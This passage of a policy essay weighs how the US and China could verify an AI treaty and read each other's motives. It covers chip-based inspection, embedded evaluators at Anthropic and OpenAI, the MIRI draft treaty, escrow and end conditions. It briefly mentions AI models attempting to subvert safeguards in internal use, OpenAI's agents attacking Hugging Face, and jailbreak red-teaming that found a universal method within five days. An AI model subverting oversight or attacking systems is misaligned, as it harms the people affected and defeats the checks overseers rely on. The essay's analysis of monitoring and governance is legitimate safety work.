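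Still, monitoring can show that the proposer bears the burden it asks of others. If American data centres had the same slow connections as Chinese ones and lost the same ability to generate video, Chinese officials could see that the limit also hurt American companies. This evidence is weaker if the proposer chose a method that happens to suit its own companies, such as one that hampers video generation when they mostly sell text.

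Ambiguous results also test a government's motives. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a suspicious finding, from requesting clarification to temporarily shutting down the chips. If a government demands a shutdown when a rival's power readings look odd but wants only a request for clarification when its own do, others can reasonably doubt that safety is its main concern.

Reliable inspection would also make broad chip bans harder to excuse. American chip controls block harmless uses in China along with dangerous ones. Baker and colleagues argue that the United States might be able to lift broad bans and still protect its security if it could verify how buyers used exported chips. If Washington kept a ban after such checks had proved reliable, it could no longer claim that it couldn't tell safe uses from dangerous ones. Keeping the ban would then be better evidence of a strategic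 or protective motive than clean inspection reports would be.

### Inspection as a cover for espionage

The inspected country has suspicions too. A foreign team that re-runs a developer's training work can't avoid seeing secrets as easily as nuclear inspectors could. Three main proposals aim to protect those secrets.

#### Reports from the chips

Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. A chip could then test a model and release only a signed result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that works on private computing.

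A treaty would need much stronger security than a pilot between friendly organisations. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Nvidia didn't design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. China and the United States would also have to trust reports from chips designed by each other's companies. If the existing chips proved too weak, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

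#### Jointly built equipment

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals could build monitoring devices that neither has secretly altered. They could design a device together and make each engineer justify every choice. Or each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Each side could also build the protective enclosure for the other's chips, since it would want that enclosure to be hard to open.

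A hidden weakness can look like an ordinary design decision. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be 63 per cent. But stealing a model may take only one altered device, and the chance of testing that one is 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore protects the treaty better than it protects the inspected country's secrets.

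#### Tests with private results

The inspecting country could instead supply a small set of computers and guard them against tampering, while the inspected country controlled everything that left the room. The inspected country would load its model, and the inspectors would run their program. The only output would be a pass or a fail, which would tell a spy almost nothing.

Private testing gives an honest inspector very little to work with. An inspector who finds an odd result normally wants to look closer, but each extra answer reveals more about the model. AI auditors might investigate freely and then have their memories wiped, but nobody yet knows whether both sides could trust them. The results of a private test are also only as reliable as the test itself. This is a small problem for a limit on computation, which inspectors can calculate, but a large one for a rule that a model must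 be safe. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to make sure that results tell us much beyond the specific settings of the test.

A government that turns inspectors away and says it fears espionage may be telling the truth. Others can test this by offering methods that don't expose code, such as counting chips or slowing the connections between them. If it refuses those as well, and won't help pay for better tools, its explanation becomes much less convincing.

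### Evaluators inside American companies

The closest thing to such inspection today is the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. They have made real progress, but the companies still set most of the terms.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

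The next arrangement was more independent. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can't veto what they publish, though it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

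OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged. He seems to be right, since OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs.

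OpenAI's firing of three employees in October also raised doubts about how freely its staff can talk to outsiders. The company fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees who fear dismissal will be less willing to speak. A treaty's whistleblower programme would face the same problem, except that whistleblowers would fear a government rather than an employer.

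Unlike inspectors who count chips, embedded evaluators can read a company's internal discussions and ask its researchers why it delayed a model. Their reports might eventually contain good evidence about whether the company acts on its stated concerns. But they study companies, not the US government, and a Chinese official has no particular reason to trust an American non-profit that the companies invited in.

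Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture from METR by default, because the evaluators may also work for other AI companies and the details could leak. If it is this cautious with a friendly organisation bound by confidentiality agreements, it would almost certainly refuse to show the same details to a Chinese inspector.

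## How can an agreement leave a hidden economic motive with little to gain?

Inspectors can't tell whether a government fears AI or is protecting its companies' lead, because either kind of government would let them in. But negotiators can write terms that make the motive matter less. Some terms would lead a government that is protecting its companies to refuse, which would reveal its motive. Others would let it sign but leave it little extra economic benefit.

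Removing the profit from restrictions is usually safer than making it more burdensome to join the agreement, since burdens that deter a protectionist government may also deter a sincere one. Removing the profit also works whether or not anyone learns the government's motive. Most of these terms do less against a strategic motive, because no payment makes up for military inferiority.

### A draft treaty and an off switch

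The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published a draft treaty based on the premise that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research on better algorithms and place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under supervision. People could keep using existing AI. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Executive Council that governs the system, and a technical body would do the daily work.

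Earlier that year, two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), described a looser arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide on demand. It could have several levels, which would halt different activities for different lengths of time. They want a long halt eventually, but for now they mainly ask the world to keep the option open.

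The draft treaty imposes large costs at once, so every government would ask who gains. The off switch restricts much less until somebody uses it, so a protectionist government has less reason to promote it. But it matters a great deal who controls the switch. Barnett and Scher mention the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states as options. If the US government alone controlled it, it could halt Chinese developers and spare American ones. They suggest a multilateral treaty with the same duties for everyone, which would largely remove that worry.

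Other parts of Barnett and Scher's agenda would alarm Beijing. They say the United States might halt first, a sacrifice that would signal it takes the danger seriously, but also that forcing other countries to halt first might be easier politically. They ask how to concentrate AI development in the United States, for example through tight chip controls and subsidies for American AI. They raise these as research questions, and they reject a race for American dominance. Still, a government that built the off switch by first concentrating AI development at home and forcing others to halt would be dominant before it had a treaty.

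### An eight-month lead under three limits

A limit should bind the leader at least as tightly as everyone else, but "equally" can mean several things. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the gap between two states is eight months. The leader's best model is at level 20 and the follower's is at level 12, and each gains one level a month when nothing holds it back. They consider three limits:

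- An equal freeze: both stop where they are.
- An equal cap: neither may go above level 20.
- A staged cap: neither may train a new model above level 14 at first. The ceiling rises by two levels every three months, provided that inspections go well, until it reaches 20. The leader may keep using the models it already has.

| Limit | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | If the leader proposes it | If the follower proposes it |
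|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Equal freeze | 8 | 8 | Weak evidence of a safety motive | Strong evidence |
| Equal cap | 2 | 0 | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
| Staged cap | 4 | 0 | Fairly strong evidence | Some evidence, because it accepts inspection and a slower climb |

Under the freeze, the leader keeps its eight-month lead, as it would with no agreement, but no longer has to spend anything to keep it. A protective government would want that saving.

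A sincere leader may fear the equal cap because a follower that walked out after six months would already have closed six months of the eight-month gap. Under the staged cap, it would have closed only four, and the leader could stop the follower's climb as soon as an inspection failed. In the earlier example, because of fear of the equal cap, accepting a common ceiling raised the estimated chance that the leader was sincere from 40 per cent to only 50. If 55 per cent of sincere leaders and 25 per cent of insincere ones would accept a staged cap, acceptance would raise the estimate from 40 to 59 per cent.

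In practice, limits cap the computation used to train a model rather than the model's level of ability, which favors whoever has the better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, an eight-month lead in algorithms is worth about 2.1 times as much computation (3 to the power of 8/12). A state with that lead would therefore get a more capable model than a rival that trained at the same legal maximum.

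Scher and colleagues say their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. This is true in that American companies could no longer extend their lead. But the treaty's ceiling is below the computation already used to train several near-frontier models, which people could keep using, and its research restrictions would make it hard for followers to improve their algorithms. So in its first years the treaty would work more like the equal freeze than the equal cap. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for a staged ceiling, or for access to American models that had passed safety tests.

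### Measured danger and the people who measure it

A protectionist government has less to gain from a rule that restricts a specific danger than from one that restricts a specific country. If the rule covered any model that could carry out cyberattacks of an agreed severity by itself, the leading country's companies would probably reach the limit first. Finke gives this ability as an example, along with copying itself without help and doing a large share of today's mental work. He thinks such limits might not need separate conditions for lifting them, because they would apply only to dangerous systems.

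The objection to such a rule, which is also an argument for compute thresholds, is that nobody can yet measure danger well enough to write it. Finke adds that developers could get around current definitions of dangerous abilities, and that governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. That disagreement would allow commercial interests to influence the rule again. For instance, a country whose companies sold automated research would have a reason to call it harmless.

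The best available reply is to start with a computation threshold and let a joint scientific body adjust it as it tests models. The MIRI draft does roughly this. Its technical body could test the models that countries train within the limits and propose new thresholds. The tests wouldn't give governments access to one another's models, so no government could use the tests to study a competitor's product. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both members of the council approved it.

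The two vetoes stop either government from moving a threshold by itself, but they also let a government block changes to a threshold it likes. Suppose the scientists find that models slightly above the limit are harmless and recommend raising it. A leader that profits from the limit could veto the change. Scher and colleagues see the difficulty of relaxing the rules as a strength, because governments will come under pressure to weaken them too early. They have a point, since a limit that is too loose could allow irreversible harm, while one that is too tight mostly costs money.

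An agreement could let a government keep its veto but require it to publish a technical reason each time it used the veto. Scientists elsewhere could then check whether the reason fitted the test results. Security agencies would object that some reasons reveal how to build a weapon or where spies have looked. In those cases the government could show the evidence to the joint body in private and publish only the conclusion. A determined government could still invent reasons, but it would have to keep them consistent for years.

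The draft already has a similar requirement for states that use force. A government that sabotaged or bombed a data centre to stop superintelligence would have to state publicly what it had targeted, why, and under what conditions it would stop. The council would then review the action, but it acts only by consensus, so if the United States or China had carried out the attack, that country could block a finding against itself.

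Ordinary approvals have fewer safeguards. A training run between the two thresholds would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Either could refuse, and the article on training doesn't require them to explain why. An American inspector could delay a Chinese company's medical model for a few months while an American competitor finished its own. The Chinese inspector could do the same in return, which might deter both from misusing refusals but might also lead them to trade favours.

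Companies in other countries could not retaliate in this way. Any member could raise a concern and expect a reply within five days, and all members could attend a review conference every three years. But the council could amend the treaty without other members' consent. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the treaty can change quickly, and they would allow the council to grow. An Indian or French developer could still suspect the two largest AI powers of dividing the market between themselves. An appeal to scientists from neither country would help, and it needn't slow urgent decisions if the limit stayed in force during the appeal.

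### Keeping the bargain away from trade

Governments should agree not to trade safety limits for lower tariffs, chip licences or soybean purchases. If they traded one, nobody could tell whether they later changed the limit because the danger had changed or because they had been offered a better deal. The American fee on H200 sales shows how quickly safety and economic motives become hard to tell apart.

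Diplomats would object that they could not reach agreements without linking issues. Some linkage is also unavoidable in an AI treaty, because chips are both a traded good and the main means of enforcement. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to non-members and might attract members by offering them computing for permitted uses. The Montreal Protocol also combined trade restrictions with payments to poorer members.

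A reward for joining need not cast doubt on the limit if it cannot influence where the limit is set. A government can offer a fixed payment, for example, provided that the payment stays the same when scientists tighten or relax the limit. Negotiators could also write into the treaty that a trade dispute never justifies suspending inspections. The withdrawal clause in the MIRI draft, which resembles those in several arms treaties, already offers some of this protection. It allows a state to leave only over extraordinary events "related to the subject matter" of the agreement, which would exclude a trade dispute over steel.

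Payments can also remove most of the profit. Suppose a limit keeps foreign competitors off the market and earns the leader's companies an extra $6 billion a year. If their government taxed that money, it would stay in the country, so the government would still gain. If the country instead paid $5 billion into a common fund for the states whose companies lost sales, it would keep $1 billion. A protectionist government would then have little reason to propose the limit, while one that mainly feared the danger would be giving up money it hadn't been seeking.

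The companies would fight this, and they could fairly say that nobody can measure how much of their income comes from the limit. A fixed contribution based on their total AI sales would be easier to calculate but cruder, because it would sometimes charge companies that had gained nothing.

States could share AI instead of money. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft treaty, aimed to let people everywhere benefit from safe systems while the most powerful ones remained off limits. A follower that could use the leader's best permitted models would lose less by staying behind. Barnett and Scher ask what such a country could do if the state that controlled the models broke its word. When Washington suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign users could do little about it. Copies of the models on computers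 in the receiving country would be harder to cut off, but also harder to recall if someone found a dangerous use for them. Money is therefore the better compensation for models near the danger threshold, and access makes more sense for models well below it.

### Assets in escrow

An asset is in escrow when a third party holds it and releases it only on agreed conditions. States could deposit money, chips or the ability to switch off a data centre, and would lose their deposit if they broke the agreement or left without following the exit rules. A sincere state would expect to get its deposit back.

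Scher and colleagues don't use the word, but they mention three arrangements that would work in a similar way:

- Each side installs switches in the other's data centres that can permanently shut them down.
- New chips need continuing approval from several governments to keep working.
- States place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

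They left all three out of the draft in favour of milder deterrents. Even so, a state that withdrew would have to disable its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment or place them under council-approved control, which is a severe penalty if anyone can enforce it. Finke doubts that states will have such control over each other's chips and assumes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

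Holding deposits in escrow can deter insincere states, but it can also keep sincere ones out if they fear losing their deposits unfairly. Suppose a state plans to sign, wait until its rivals have fallen behind and then leave to race ahead, which it values at 30. If it forfeits a deposit worth 40 by leaving, it loses more than it gains. Now suppose a sincere state values the reduced danger at 15 and loses 10 by limiting its own companies. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the custodian wrongly keeps its deposit, it expects to lose another 4, so it still gains 1 by joining. If the chance is 15 per cent, that expected loss rises to 6 and the state stays out.

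So escrow works only with a custodian that both sides trust, and rivals may not be able to find one. Generals would also object to a switch that an enemy could press in a war over something else. States could reduce this risk by depositing only civilian assets, or by requiring two of three keyholders, including one neutral country, to agree before anyone used the switch. Escrow also does nothing about a government that means to obey the treaty for as long as its companies profit from it, and solving that problem depends on how the limit ends.

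### What would end a limit

Finke examined the START, Washington Naval, non-proliferation, nuclear-ban, anti-ballistic missile and biological weapons treaties, along with the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. He found that none specifies what achievement would end it. Their terms for ending mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early. That makes sense for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. Most supporters of a limit on AI, however, say they want it only until AI is safe enough.

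Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and one for ending the agreement a termination condition. A good relaxation condition should accurately reflect the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have a precedent of working in earlier treaties. He ranks accuracy first and precedent last. He also warns that some people would try to satisfy a condition without making AI safer, while others might work to keep the agreement in place after safe development had become possible. A protectionist government would belong to the second group.

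The table below gives Finke's rating of how accurately each condition would reflect the danger, and a way a government or company could exploit that condition.

| What would end or relax the limit | Accuracy | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the consent of all members | Medium | Withhold consent while its companies profit |
| A fixed date | Low | Prepare in advance and race ahead on the day |
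| Extraordinary events that let one state leave | Low | Choose a convenient event |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | Cause an incident to keep the limit in place |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | Refuse to join, if its membership is required |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Dispute the evidence |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Delay agreement on them |

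Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition but the hardest to define. Finke considers asking a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. Governments might reject its answer because they worry more about unemployment or tolerate more risk. Narrower questions would be easier to settle. One possible test is to pay people to try to make a powerful model produce harmful output, and to relax the limit only if they all fail. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden requests. Relaxing a limit based on that result would have been premature, because several people found such a method within five days when the developers opened a challenge to the public.

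Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would write conditions for relaxing its limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end.

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment research has succeeded for years, experts agree that its methods work, controls on misuse are strong, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. It adds that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. These are real problems, but a longer list gives a government that profits from the restrictions more reasons to keep them, and unemployment in particular will never be solved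 to everyone's satisfaction.

An open-ended limit invites suspicion because, if each side has a veto, the limit stays in place whenever governments disagree, and whoever gains from it can wait. A protected lead worth $6 billion a year would be worth $30 billion over a five-year term, but its value under a treaty with no end date has no clear ceiling. A leading state that offers an end date gives up what the lead would have been worth after that date, an uncertain but possibly enormous sum.

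An end date helps the opposite kind of insincere government, one that wants to race and is willing to wait. Under Finke's plan, such a government could refuse an extension after five years, even if AI was still very dangerous. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, since aligning a superintelligence could take decades. If they are right, a fixed term reassures rivals but undermines the treaty's purpose.

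It may be possible to make renewal depend on evidence instead. The limits could lapse after each term unless the joint scientific body had published a finding that a named danger remained. A leader could then no longer keep the limits by doing nothing, and a racer couldn't end them by refusing to vote. But both would try to control the scientists, and governments might not give a committee so much power. Finke's plan requires members to approve the conditions themselves for much the same reason.

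The notice period for withdrawal involves a similar conflict. Finke recommends four months, because a company once built a frontier data centre in about that time and members should be able to respond if an outsider does the same. Scher and colleagues require 12 months. In the eight-month example, if the leader accepted the equal cap and gave notice on the first day, it would still be four months ahead when it left after four months' notice. With 12 months' notice, the follower would have caught up by then. A longer notice period therefore leaves a leader less to gain by joining and then leaving, but it also delays all members' response to an outsider that builds quickly.

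The withdrawing state usually decides what counts as an extraordinary event, whatever the notice period. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea cited American hostility when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

### When reassurance makes a treaty worse

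Several of these terms could reassure a rival while making the world less safe. The equal cap lets the follower climb to level 20. If level 20 is already dangerous, two states would have dangerous systems instead of one. Shared models could reach criminals, and hackers might find the switches that shut down data centres. A sincere leader could reject all of these terms on safety grounds. It would have a better case if it offered a lower cap for everyone, including itself, than if it simply refused.

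Other terms might be unacceptable at home. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) say it is wise to talk to other governments but "foolish for the United States to tie its own hands". They argue that if the United States accepts binding limits, other countries will use them to catch up or race ahead. They think governments cheat when their security is at stake, and that rivals won't grant the deep access to models, data and code that inspectors would need. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means when people within a single country can't.

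McBride and Thierer's doubts about access are well founded, since even friendly evaluators can't see everything at American AI companies. Their argument about cheating is weaker, because limits on computation need less access than limits on values or speech, and inspectors can begin by counting chips. They also wrote in January 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and thought AI unlikely to create new threats from weapons of mass destruction. Someone who now considers the danger larger should accept more risk of being cheated. But McBride and Thierer describe the politics accurately. A president who signed the equal cap would have to explain to voters why the country had agreed to let China catch up, and proving that its safety motive was sincere would be a weak justification.

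### The case for modest exchanges first

Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will for their treaty, so they sketch a hypothetical path that starts much smaller, though they don't recommend it as the route to take. The American and Chinese leaders would start by jointly promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. The two governments would begin to share information about risks and make limited declarations about chips. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other in advance about very large training runs. Once a year, each would confidentially describe its most consequential AI systems, including their purpose, abilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not their weights or algorithms. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits and test ways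 to verify them.

These exchanges offer little to a government that wants to protect its own companies, since telling a rival that a training run will start in March doesn't keep the rival's products off the market. An insincere government could take part just as easily, so at first the exchanges are weak evidence of motive. They would become more useful over time. If American satellites later found a large data centre that China had left off its list, or Chinese satellites found an unlisted American one, the omission would be informative, and several years of accurate lists would make a larger bargain less frightening. McBride and Thierer object to binding limits but not to dialogue, so a first step of this kind might also survive a change of government in Washington.

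The US-China dialogue announced in September 2026 could begin with advance notice of training runs, which needs no new technology. Companies would worry about revealing their release schedules, though a notice could give the size of the run and leave out its purpose.

Governments that start small may never go further. This is a problem because Barnett and Scher want the off switch ready before anyone needs it, and part of the infrastructure would take years to build. A government that wanted to keep its lead could also welcome endless talks, which would let it look responsible while its companies carried on. The two sides could guard against this by agreeing at the start on a date for each step and building the verification equipment while they were still only exchanging information. A government that kept attending the meetings but stopped paying for the equipment would then have to explain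 why.
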